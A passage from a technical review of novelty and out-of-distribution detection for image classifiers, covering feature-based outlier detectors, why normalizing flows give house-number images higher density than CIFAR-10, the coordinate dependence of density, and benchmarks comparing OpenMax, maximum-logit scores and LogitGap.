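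Neither detector matched the maximum logit of the ordinary softmax network, which scored 0.776. Even on the triplet features, Isolation Forest was only level with the maximum softmax probability, at 0.686. Garrepalli found the triplet loss hard to tune and reports results for CIFAR-10 only, so its performance with 80 known classes is unknown.

### Larger classifiers

Garrepalli's classifiers were weak, labelling about 86% of known images correctly on CIFAR-10 and about 56% on CIFAR-100. Garrepalli acknowledges that these accuracies are well below the best published results. A network that mislabels almost half of its known images can hardly provide good features for spotting novel ones. This probably also explains why the oracle scored only 0.809 on CIFAR-100 when the encoder had trained on all 100 classes. The experiments predate today's large pretrained encoders and leave out self-supervised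 methods such as SimCLR, which train an encoder without class labels.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on larger networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. Their oracle was a linear classifier that separated known from novel feature vectors. It still made errors on the harder novel sets. A nonlinear oracle might do better, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call these errors irreducible for any method that uses the features. Dietterich had warned that linear models in particular may not find the information easily.

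Their evidence on irrelevant features is stronger. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the known and novel features together. They kept only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

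But nobody can make that selection without the novel images, because different kinds of novelty show up in different features. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped with novel ImageNet classes made the Mahalanobis score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs.

Larger encoders reduced the loss of information only slowly. Even with the largest encoder that Li and colleagues tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained without labels on a huge set of internet images, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on novel ImageNet classes. Pretraining also blurs what counts as novel. Li and colleagues took their novel classes from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and some of the best networks in their wider comparison had trained on that collection before learning the 1,000 known classes. Those networks had a sudden jump in AUROC with hardly any change in accuracy.

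## Density models of images and of features

A detector that works on a classifier's features can't recover information the classifier has discarded. A density model of the images themselves avoids this problem. It learns without class labels which images are common in the training set, so an image with a low density should be novel. The score is again the surprisal −log P, but P now comes from a neural network over pixels instead of a bell curve over features.

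### How a flow assigns a density to an image

A normalizing flow is a neural network f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size and has an exact inverse. Training pushes the vectors z towards a standard normal distribution, whose density p_Z has a simple formula. The density of the image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

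The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. This stretching affects the density of x because density is probability per unit of volume. In one dimension, if z = f(x) = 2x and z is standard normal, then the density of z at 0 is 0.399 and the density of x at 0 is 2 × 0.399 = 0.798.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, and a determinant of that size would normally take far too long to compute. RealNVP and Glow, two widely used flows, avoid the problem with coupling layers. Each layer copies some of the entries unchanged and feeds them to a small network, whose output shifts and scales the remaining entries. Because the layer keeps the copied entries, one can recompute the shift and scale and undo them. The log determinant is just the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

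*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea of using density to detect novelty to Christopher Bishop, who proposed it in 1994. The idea is appealing because a density, unlike logits, has to integrate to 1, so it can't be high everywhere, and training raises it on the known images. A flow is also invertible, so its latent vector z, unlike logits, retains everything in the image.

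### House numbers score higher than the training images

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed the density it assigned to images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. They report bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of entries, so lower values mean a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Known test images | Novel test images |
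|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The difference of 1.075 bits applies to each of an image's 3,072 entries, so the average house-number image has a log density about 3,300 bits higher than the average CIFAR-10 test image. Its density is therefore about 2^3300 times as high. The CIFAR-10 training images averaged 3.386 bits per entry, only slightly fewer than the test images, so overfitting isn't the cause.

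Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, report AUROCs for the same pair of datasets. With low density taken as the sign of novelty, RealNVP scored 0.060 and Glow 0.055, so the ranking is almost perfectly backwards. Reversing it would not give a usable detector, because its direction depends on which dataset is the known one. With SVHN as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, RealNVP scored 0.984 without any reversal.

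Nalisnick and colleagues also found the problem in models other than flows, including a PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not help. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

Their own explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation around them. They approximate the log density by a quadratic around the shared mean, which gives

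average log p(novel) − average log p(known) ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_novel − Σ_known)]

where H contains the second derivatives of log p at the mean and the two Σ are covariance matrices of the pixels. If the log density curves downwards from the mean, data with less spread get higher values. SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels. For a version of Glow whose stretching factor is the same for every image, the formula predicts a higher density for SVHN whatever the network's weights are.

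Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude, and the result about arbitrary weights doesn't cover ordinary Glow. But an experiment supported the approximation. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks their variance, raised the density of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. The same effect occurs in the previous section's example of 512 features, where the slightly smaller spread of novel images pushed the AUROC below 0.5.

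### Typicality

The region of highest density in a high-dimensional distribution may contain almost no samples. In a standard normal distribution with 512 dimensions, the squared length of a sample averages 512, so samples have lengths near √512, or about 22.6. The log density at a point z is −½‖z‖² plus a constant, so it is about 256 nats (natural-log units) higher at the centre than at an average sample. But samples almost never land near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume.

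This suggests that SVHN images could have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 and still never appear in it. In 2019 Nalisnick and others therefore proposed a typicality test that flags inputs whose log density is far from the average in either direction. In the 512-dimensional example, the log density of samples has a standard deviation of 16 nats, so the log density at the centre is 16 standard deviations above the average and the test easily flags it.

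In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject typicality as an explanation. One objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time. In 100 tosses, the most probable single sequence is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads. All heads is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with exactly 75. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads keeps the set the same size and slightly raises its total probability. The typical set's small size and high total probability therefore can't justify calling all heads an outlier.

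They also object that typicality requires the two datasets to overlap, so a house number could in principle be a draw from the CIFAR-10 distribution, and no detector could separate the two perfectly. But this proves only that the error rate is above zero. Two distributions can overlap everywhere and still differ so much that a detector would make fewer than one mistake in a billion images.

Overlap can also make a worse density model the better detector. Zhang and colleagues showed this by using a trained Glow model as the source of the familiar images, so that they knew the exact density. They then trained a second Glow model for only 50 epochs on 40,000 samples from the first. With celebrity photographs from CelebA as the novel images, the true density reached an AUROC of 0.96 and the second model's density reached 0.98. The second model assigned lower densities to both kinds of image,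 but the drop was larger for the celebrity photographs.

A typicality test can catch SVHN whether its high density is real or an error, so success on such pairs doesn't show which is the case. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that novel images also pass the test if their densities are distributed like those of known images. Versions that pool several images assume that a batch is either all known or all novel, but batches from a camera trap may be mixed.

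### Local pixel correlations

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the cause in the flow's coupling layers, where the likelihood favors large scales. Large scales also make z long, which lowers its density under the normal distribution, unless the shift first cancels most of the value being scaled. A layer can therefore raise the likelihood by predicting the entries it changes from the ones it copies.

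In the usual checkerboard pattern, each changed pixel is surrounded by copied ones. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the changed pixels are easy to predict from the copied ones, and just as easy in images unlike any in the training set. A RealNVP trained on clothing predicted the changed pixels of handwritten digits well. Smooth images are the easiest to predict, which is why images of house numbers and plain colours get high densities.

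When the researchers replaced the checkerboard with a split into top and bottom halves, the flow's first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to predict the top. They call this co-adaptation, and it also worked on digits that were not in the flow's training data.

They then tried to block both shortcuts by narrowing the small network inside each coupling layer, so that it could no longer pass on detailed pixel values. With this change, a flow trained on clothing gave digits lower densities than clothing. The ranking also improved for a flow trained on CelebA, but house numbers still received slightly higher densities than faces. These results make pixel correlations the best-supported explanation of the effect in flows, although part of it remains unexplained.

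Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 images and lower that of SVHN images, and it separated the two datasets clearly. But CelebA images, which were not used in this training, still had likelihoods similar to those of CIFAR-10. An engineer using this method would therefore need examples of each kind of novelty in advance.

The training objective alone can't prevent a model from assigning high density to novel images. For any bounded density and finite set of training images, there is another density with the same values on the training images and arbitrarily high values on any chosen novel images. It can be built by moving probability from regions away from the training images into tiny regions around the novel ones. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so which one a network learns depends on its architecture and how training proceeds.

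### Model error and the limits of any detector

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to misestimation. They hold that a house number has zero probability under the true CIFAR-10 distribution and that the model wrongly gives it a high density. This is compatible with the pixel-correlation account, which describes how a flow might make such an error.

A model can be very wrong about house numbers and still fit its own data well. They give a small example with a million known images, all equally likely, and 10,000 novel ones with a true probability of zero. If a model moves 1% of the probability to the novel images, each novel image has probability 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 for each known image. Yet the average negative log-likelihood on known images rises only from 13.82 to 13.83. With 100 novel images, moving 0.01% is enough to make each novel image more probable than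 each known one, and the model would generate a novel image only once in 10,000 samples.

The argument holds only if the novel images occupy much less volume than the known ones. Zhang and colleagues consider this plausible for SVHN, because there are far more ways to fill an image with texture than to fill it smoothly. They admit that nobody can test whether the true distributions are disjoint. If they are, neither good samples nor a good likelihood on held-out images guarantees good novelty detection.

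They also prove that no detector beats chance on every possible kind of novelty, even given the true distribution of the known images. A detector reduces each image to a single score, so many different images share the same score. A novel distribution can therefore produce every score as often as the known one does, while favouring different images among those that share a score. The detector's AUROC for separating the two distributions is then 0.5.

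For example, suppose the known data follow a two-dimensional standard normal distribution and the score is the log density, which depends only on distance from the centre. We can create novel points by moving each known point to a diagonal line through the centre, keeping its distance from the centre the same. The line would be obvious in a plot, but the novel points' scores are distributed exactly like those of the known points. The typicality test also fails on them because it uses only the log density.

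Each score misses different kinds of novelty, so the theorem doesn't describe one that every detector misses. It also covers logit scores and distances, so density has no general advantage in detecting novelty. A detector can only be good at detecting particular kinds of novelty, so someone has to specify which kinds matter.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect density model would not be enough to detect outliers reliably. They start from the principle that converting measurements to another form without losing information shouldn't change which objects are outliers. Density violates this principle, because a conversion that stretches one region and squeezes another changes which points have high density.

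The cumulative distribution function F makes the point most sharply. F(x) is the probability of a value of at most x. If a continuous variable x has density p(x), then F has slope p(x), and the density of the new variable u = F(x) is

p(x) / F′(x) = p(x) / p(x) = 1

So u is uniform between 0 and 1. For a standard normal variable, the density at 4 is about 3,000 times lower than at 0. After conversion, these values become 0.99997 and 0.5, both with density 1. No point has low density any more, even though every value can be converted back exactly. A typicality test doesn't help either, since the log density is 0 everywhere. In several dimensions, the same conversion works one coordinate at a time, using the distribution of each coordinate given the earlier ones.

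Le Lan and Dinh also show that a suitable conversion can produce any ranking of the points, as long as the desired densities vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. Requiring the converted data to follow a standard normal distribution doesn't solve the problem in two or more dimensions, because they construct a conversion that leaves the overall distribution unchanged but swaps the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier.

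Ordinary choices about how to store pixel values can also affect density-based outlier detection. Suppose a camera stores the square of each brightness b, with b between 0 and 1. Squaring leaves the content of the picture unchanged but divides the density by 2b for each entry. An image with brightness 0.1 throughout therefore gains a factor of 9 per entry over one with brightness 0.9, or about 3.2 bits per dimension, which is roughly three times the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

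Zhang and colleagues reply that the re-ranking works only among points with nonzero density, because an image with zero density under the true distribution has zero density in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh respond that adding even slight Gaussian noise gives every image a positive density. Zhang and colleagues' argument also has little relevance to actual flows, which assign a positive density to every image.

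One solution is to divide by a second density, which describes a background of images in general. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Zhang and colleagues list several choices of background, including a model trained on perturbed copies of the known images, a general-purpose image compressor and a model of a broad collection of pictures. The two models may also share a bias towards smooth images, which would cancel too. But the background is a guess about what novel images look like, and how well the ratio works depends on how accurate that guess is.

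The same dependence affects detectors that use features. Applying an invertible linear map to all feature vectors and refitting the means and covariance doesn't change the Mahalanobis score, but a nonlinear map can change the score's ranking of images. Detection therefore depends heavily on how the encoder arranges the images.

### Flows on learned features

Kirichenko and colleagues tested flows on an encoder's output directly. They passed the images through an EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and fitted RealNVP to the resulting vectors of 1,792 features. The AUROCs improved in every pairing:

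| Known images | Novel images | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The feature vectors have more than half as many entries as the images, so high dimensionality alone can't explain the failure on pixels. The flows do better on features because the features respond to objects rather than to neighbouring pixels. The flows also ranked data correctly, on average, in two tables of physics measurements with 15 and 50 columns, where AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.88.

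However, the image tests are all far-OOD, so they provide little evidence about detecting subtler outliers, such as a new species of moth. The score of 0.733 is also modest for distinguishing house numbers from animals and vehicles. A later section covers a simpler alternative to flows for modeling features, Gaussian mixtures fitted to the features of 44 ImageNet models.

OpenHybrid, a method for open-set recognition proper, trains the encoder and the flow together. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, connect one encoder E to both a linear classifier and a flow. The training loss is

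classification loss − λ · average log p(E(x))

with λ set to 1. The classifier receives the encoder's output directly, whereas an earlier hybrid model placed it after the flow. Zhang and Li's group expected the flow's output to be less useful for telling the classes apart. At test time, the system rejects an image as novel if its log density is below a threshold. They set the threshold at the lowest log density of any training image, plus an adjustable margin. With a margin of zero, one badly atypical training image could lower the threshold for everything.

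"Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition" reports that OpenHybrid outperformed earlier open-set methods on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and that it did not give novel images the higher densities seen with flows on pixels. Joint training worked better than using a pretrained encoder. The paper suggests that the encoder rearranges the separate clusters of the known classes into a shape that suits the flow's single bell curve. Garrepalli similarly suggests that such methods may do well partly because they train the features to fit the detector, as the triplet loss did for Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor.

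Joint training brings back the problem of coordinates in another form, because the loss contains the density of the features rather than of the image. An encoder can raise that density by shrinking all its feature vectors. Halving 512 features multiplies their density by 2^512, and doubling the classifier's weights can cancel the effect on classification. Uniform shrinking lowers the loss but doesn't improve detection, because the ranking of images stays the same. Something else in the network or the training has to limit the shrinking.

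### Isolation Forest on autoencoder codes

An autoencoder learns features without class labels. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. An unusual code or a large difference between the image and its reconstruction may indicate novelty. Garrepalli tried both measures, using Isolation Forest to score the codes, and trained autoencoders with and without a loss term that penalises codes of large squared length.

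| Dataset | Score | AUROC, regularised | AUROC, unregularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Isolation Forest on codes | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| MNIST digits | Reconstruction error | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Isolation Forest on codes | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reconstruction error | 0.58 | 0.61 |

On MNIST, the penalty took Isolation Forest from useless to nearly perfect at detecting novel digits. Reconstruction error separated known from novel digits well with or without the penalty, which suggests that the unregularised network had also learned what the known digits look like. But its codes were apparently arranged in a way that Isolation Forest couldn't use. This is the clearest case in Garrepalli's experiments of an outlier detector succeeding on learned features.

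On CIFAR-10, regularisation made almost no difference. Garrepalli suspects this is because the backgrounds are often complicated in CIFAR-10 but plain in MNIST. An autoencoder has to reproduce every pixel, so much of its code may describe grass, sky and lighting rather than the object. The results come from a single split of the classes for each dataset, without confidence intervals, and Garrepalli had trouble training the autoencoders. The difference between 0.52 and 0.50 is therefore meaningless, but the difference between 0.99 and 0.52 on MNIST is too large to dismiss easily.

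Garrepalli also tried a masked autoregressive flow, another density model, but it didn't perform very well. The suggested reason is that flows keep all the dimensions of their input, while natural images vary along far fewer. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because Kirichenko and colleagues' flow also kept all 1,792 dimensions of its feature input and still separated most pairs almost perfectly.

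## A plain classifier scored by its largest logit

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, the first open-set method designed for deep networks. OpenMax is an outlier detector that measures how far an image's logits lie from those of the training images in each known class, whereas Garrepalli's detectors worked on features. A few years later, a plain classifier trained with more care and scored by its largest logit beat OpenMax and matched the best of its successors.

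### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult had two objections to softmax. Its probabilities must add up to 1 over the known classes, which leaves no room for "none of these". Researchers had also generated "fooling images" that people can't recognise but that a network assigns to a known class with near certainty. Such an image needs only one logit well above the rest to get a high probability.

A real photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the hammerhead logit and also the logits of other sharks, whales and large fish, while those of birds and baseballs stay low. A fooling image for "hammerhead" raises the hammerhead logit but rarely reproduces the rest of this pattern.

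OpenMax uses a classifier's logits to test whether an image is an outlier. For each class, it averages the logit vectors of the training images that the network labels correctly, then computes each image's distance from that average. It fits a Weibull distribution, a curve used to model extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve converts a new image's distance into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class.

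OpenMax applies the test to the ten classes with the highest logits. It removes part of each logit, a larger part when the outlier probability is higher, and uses the total removed as the logit of an extra class called "unknown". If it removes 60% of a top logit of 10, the class keeps 4 and "unknown" gets 6. If we ignore the other classes, softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 88%.

OpenMax rejects an image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is below a threshold. Bendale and Boult kept the threshold because a novel object related to a known class, such as an unfamiliar shark, can produce the expected pattern at a low overall level. They also found that OpenMax was unlikely to reject close variants of known classes.

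"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early ImageNet network with an accuracy of about 57%. The test set had 50,000 images of the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 images of 360 novel classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax classified 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. But half of the images it was supposed to reject were fooling images, which it handled especially well, so the overall gain is weak evidence about novel objects.

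### An undertrained baseline

In 2018 Lawrence Neal and colleagues assembled the benchmarks that most open-set papers later used. On the hardest one, OpenMax had a published AUROC of 0.576 and the maximum softmax probability had 0.577. Later papers used such softmax figures as their baseline and reported beating them by wide margins.

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) traced the baseline's low AUROC of 0.577 to networks trained for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training data. When they trained the same kind of network for 100 epochs with ordinary settings, the AUROC rose to 0.689.

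The experiments used six benchmarks. For MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, six classes are known and four are novel. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 have four known classes from CIFAR-10 and either 10 or 50 novel ones from CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet, the hardest, has 20 known classes and 180 novel ones. Each result is an average over five draws of the known and novel classes. The classifier is a small convolutional network with 128 features.

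Vaze and colleagues then improved the training with standard techniques. They trained for 600 epochs, gradually lowered the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), and used RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images. On TinyImageNet, label smoothing also helped. It lowers the target probability of the correct class from 100% and spreads the difference over the other classes. They chose the settings for RandAugment and label smoothing by accuracy on known images alone.

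These are the steps on TinyImageNet, each added to the previous ones:

| Change | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, maximum softmax | 64.3% | 0.689 |
| Maximum logit instead of softmax | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 epochs, gradual learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| RandAugment | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 epochs, with learning-rate restarts | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 82.5% | 0.784 |
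| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 0.840 |

They left out the ensemble when comparing their baseline with other methods. Those methods included OpenHybrid, the jointly trained classifier and flow described in the previous section, and adversarial reciprocal point learning (ARPL). For each class, ARPL learns a point that represents everything the class is not. An image's score for a class grows with its distance from that point, and an image close to all the points counts as novel. The version called ARPL+CS also trains on generated "confusing samples" that stand in for novel images.

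| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, old figures | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| OpenMax | 0.981 | 0.894 | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.576 |
| OpenHybrid | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.793 |
| ARPL+CS | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.910 | 0.971 | 0.951 | 0.782 |
| Maximum softmax, better training | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.901 | 0.956 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
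| Maximum logit, better training | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.830 |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 0.992 | 0.968 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.825 |

The maximum logit beat the earlier published figures of OpenHybrid and ARPL+CS on SVHN, CIFAR+10, CIFAR+50 and TinyImageNet, four of the six benchmarks. On CIFAR+50, however, a larger network trained with ARPL's predecessor had already reached 0.968. With the same training improvements, ARPL+CS had an average within 0.001 of the maximum logit's.

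Better training accounted for 0.139 of the 0.156 rise in average AUROC over the old baseline, and the switch from softmax to logits for only 0.017. An open-set paper that trained its own network well and copied the old baseline figures could therefore report a large improvement with almost any scoring rule.

These results don't settle whether logit scores beat outlier detectors, because Vaze and colleagues didn't run both on the same network. OpenHybrid, which scores novelty by density, had the better result on CIFAR-10. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its published results, probably because its training had used more than ten times as many epochs. ARPL relies on distance, but it trains the features to suit that distance.

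Vaze and colleagues also compared the maximum logit with published figures for the Mahalanobis score on OOD tests. The maximum logit did better with CIFAR-10 as the known data (0.951 against 0.933), but the Mahalanobis score did better with CIFAR-100 (0.841 against 0.808). The networks differed, so these comparisons are loose. In another test, the maximum logit of networks trained on CIFAR-100 was worse at detecting random noise than CIFAR-10 photographs. An outlier detector run on the pixels would presumably do better on the noise.

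### What softmax discards

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, but it does change the maximum logit. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two images with logits (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50). Both have a top-class probability of 0.70, but the maximum logit still separates them, at 0.56 and 0.98.

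Vaze and colleagues explain why the overall size of the logits might carry information about novelty. The cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for softmax classifiers, is

−ℓ_c + log(e^(ℓ_1) + … + e^(ℓ_K))

for an image of class c. In a two-class network where the correct logit leads by 1, doubling the feature vector, and with it every logit, reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. If the correct logit trails by 1, doubling raises the loss from 1.31 to 2.13. Training therefore tends to lengthen the feature vectors of easy images and to keep those of hard ones short.

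In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the feature vectors of known test images grew much longer on average during training than those of novel images, and vector length alone worked well as a novelty score. But the training loss isn't computed on novel images, so this explanation assumes the network treats them like hard images of known classes.

Switching from softmax to the maximum logit can also lower the open-set classification rate, in which a known image counts as a success only if the system both accepts it and labels it correctly. On TinyImageNet, with the basic 100-epoch training, the switch lowered this rate from 0.514 to 0.507, although it raised the AUROC from 0.689 to 0.696. Softmax probably does better on this measure because a mislabelled image often has two large logits close together, which makes its softmax probability low but not its maximum logit.

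### Accuracy and calibration

Vaze and colleagues' results support Dietterich's observation that logit scores work better with better classifiers. Across the standard benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95 for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, ARPL and ARPL+CS.

This figure mixes datasets of very different difficulty. MNIST is easy on both measures and TinyImageNet is hard on both, which would produce a correlation even if accuracy had no effect on detection. Comparisons within a single dataset are better evidence. For the training changes on TinyImageNet, the correlation was 0.93, but AUROC gains were far from proportional to accuracy gains. Moving to 200 epochs raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and AUROC by 0.052, while label smoothing, added later, raised AUROC by nearly as much (0.046) with an accuracy gain of only 1.7 points.

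On ImageNet, they compared networks of several designs on two sets of novel classes, one easy and one hard. The correlation between classification accuracy and detection of novel classes was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard one. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 on both. A vision transformer did not fit the trend, but its pretraining had included some of the supposedly novel classes. The pattern may not extend to every kind of test, since Wang and colleagues report an inverse relationship between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection on large datasets.

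Vaze and colleagues justify the correlation by appealing to calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(predicted class is correct | confidence = p) = p

With unlimited data, a network that minimises the cross-entropy loss is perfectly calibrated. For example, of the images it labels with 80% confidence, it labels 80% correctly. Vaze and colleagues assume that a network with a lower test error is closer to this ideal, and they infer that its low confidence is a better sign of novelty.

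The last step doesn't follow, because calibration concerns only images of known classes. A classifier for cats, airplanes and trucks could be perfectly calibrated on all three and still label every dog a cat with 99% confidence. Calibration also can't explain the success of the maximum logit. If we multiply every logit by ten, the ranking of images by maximum logit doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same, but the classifier becomes overconfident.

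Their best training recipe makes the problem worse. On TinyImageNet, it sets the label-smoothing parameter to 0.9, which on the usual definition reduces the target probability of the correct class to less than 15%. A network that met these targets would be very poorly calibrated, because it would be right about 84% of the time with a confidence below 15%. Yet label smoothing brought one of the largest gains in AUROC.

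A more modest explanation is that fewer known images are difficult for a better classifier, so fewer get low scores and look novel. This would raise the AUROC as long as the scores of novel images don't rise as much, which researchers have to check by experiment.

### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

As with the OOD tests, a classifier might succeed on the old open-set benchmarks by using the wrong cues, such as the background behind a porcupine when all the known classes are vehicles. The benchmarks also leave it unclear what counts as a new class. Vaze and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats that then sees a poodle. The poodle is novel if the classes are breeds, but not if they are dogs and cats.

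Their Semantic Shift Benchmark therefore uses collections in which all the classes are of one kind, such as bird species, car models or aircraft variants, and adds a large ImageNet test. Each collection has novel classes graded by their similarity to the known ones:

| Collection | Known classes | Easy novel classes | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 100 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Stanford Cars | 98 | 76 | – | 22 |
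| FGVC-Aircraft | 50 | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |

The bird dataset has 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues compared species by how often each attribute occurs in them, and graded each novel species by its similarity to the closest known one. They tried a million random choices of known species and kept the one that gave the hardest test. For aircraft, a novel variant is easy if its manufacturer is absent from the known classes and hard if it belongs to the same family as a known variant. For ImageNet, they used distances in its category tree.

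For the fine-grained tests, training started from a network pretrained without labels on Places, a dataset of scene images. The usual pretraining on ImageNet would have spoiled these tests because ImageNet contains some of the same classes.

The maximum logit scored 0.883 on easy bird species and 0.793 on the medium and hard ones combined. For aircraft, it scored 0.907 and 0.823. ARPL scored lower on all four bird and aircraft sets but slightly higher on ImageNet, with 0.793 on the easy set and 0.740 on the hard one, against 0.787 and 0.728 for the maximum logit. A score of 0.728 means the maximum logit still misorders more than a quarter of the pairs of known and novel images.

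How similar the novel classes were to the known ones mattered much more than how many there were. Increasing the number of randomly chosen ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.006, while going from the easy set to the hard one lowered it by 0.05 to 0.06. Older work measured the difficulty of a test by the ratio of known to novel classes, which doesn't reflect similarity.

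### Testing the same scores on both tasks

Researchers had developed some scores for OOD detection and others for open-set recognition. Wang and colleagues tested both groups on both tasks, starting with small networks trained mostly on CIFAR-10. Scores that did well on one task tended to do well on the other. With ordinary training, the maximum logit averaged 0.925 over all the tests, the energy score 0.926 and the maximum softmax probability 0.916. The score closest to an outlier detector was SHE, which compares an image's features with those of the training images in each class. It averaged 0.801.

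Wang and colleagues recommend scores that depend on the size of the logits, but their own large-scale results support this less clearly for novel classes than for covariate shift. With a ResNet50, the maximum logit and the maximum softmax probability both averaged 0.807 over the ImageNet and bird tests of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. On covariate shift, the maximum logit averaged 0.779 and the maximum softmax probability 0.755. Much of that lead came from artistic versions of known ImageNet classes, such as drawings and sculptures. A camera trap that has to find new species would gain almost nothing from using the maximum logit instead of the maximum softmax probability.

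Training methods can also remove the advantage. Mixup, a common technique, trains a network on blends of two images and divides the target probability between their classes. In the small OOD tests, it reduced the maximum logit's average from 0.944 to 0.866, below the 0.878 of the maximum softmax probability. Wang and colleagues suggest that dividing the target between two classes lowers the largest activations.

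They also tested Outlier Exposure, a method by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich that trains the classifier to give all known classes equal probability on extra images from outside those classes. In the small OOD tests, this raised the average of the maximum softmax probability from 0.934 to 0.986, but on TinyImageNet it lowered the AUROC from 0.798 to 0.787.

Outlier Exposure performed poorly at larger scale. Over the four collections of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the maximum logit averaged 0.84 with ordinary training. With Outlier Exposure, it averaged 0.81 when the extra images came from Places and 0.71 when they came from YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs.

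Wang and colleagues attribute this to how closely the extra images resemble the novel test images. They measured the distance between the two in feature space and found that detection got worse as this distance grew. In the small tests, the training images nearest to a novel test image were usually extra images, but at larger scale they often were not. The small tests therefore overstate how well Outlier Exposure handles novelty its users have not anticipated.

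### LogitGap

The maximum logit ignores every class except the winner. Liang and colleagues found that novel images tend to have a lower largest logit than known ones and higher logits for the remaining classes. Their score, LogitGap, uses both differences by subtracting the average of the other logits from the largest:

LogitGap = ℓ_max − (sum of the other logits) / (K − 1)

They measured the two quantities in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, whose logits score how well an image fits each class name. With ImageNet as the known data and textures as the novel data, the largest logit averaged 30.8 for known images and 28.7 for novel ones, a difference of 2.1. The other logits averaged 17.3 for known images and 18.9 for novel ones. The gap between the largest logit and the average of the others was therefore 13.5 for known images and 9.8 for novel ones, a difference of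 3.7.

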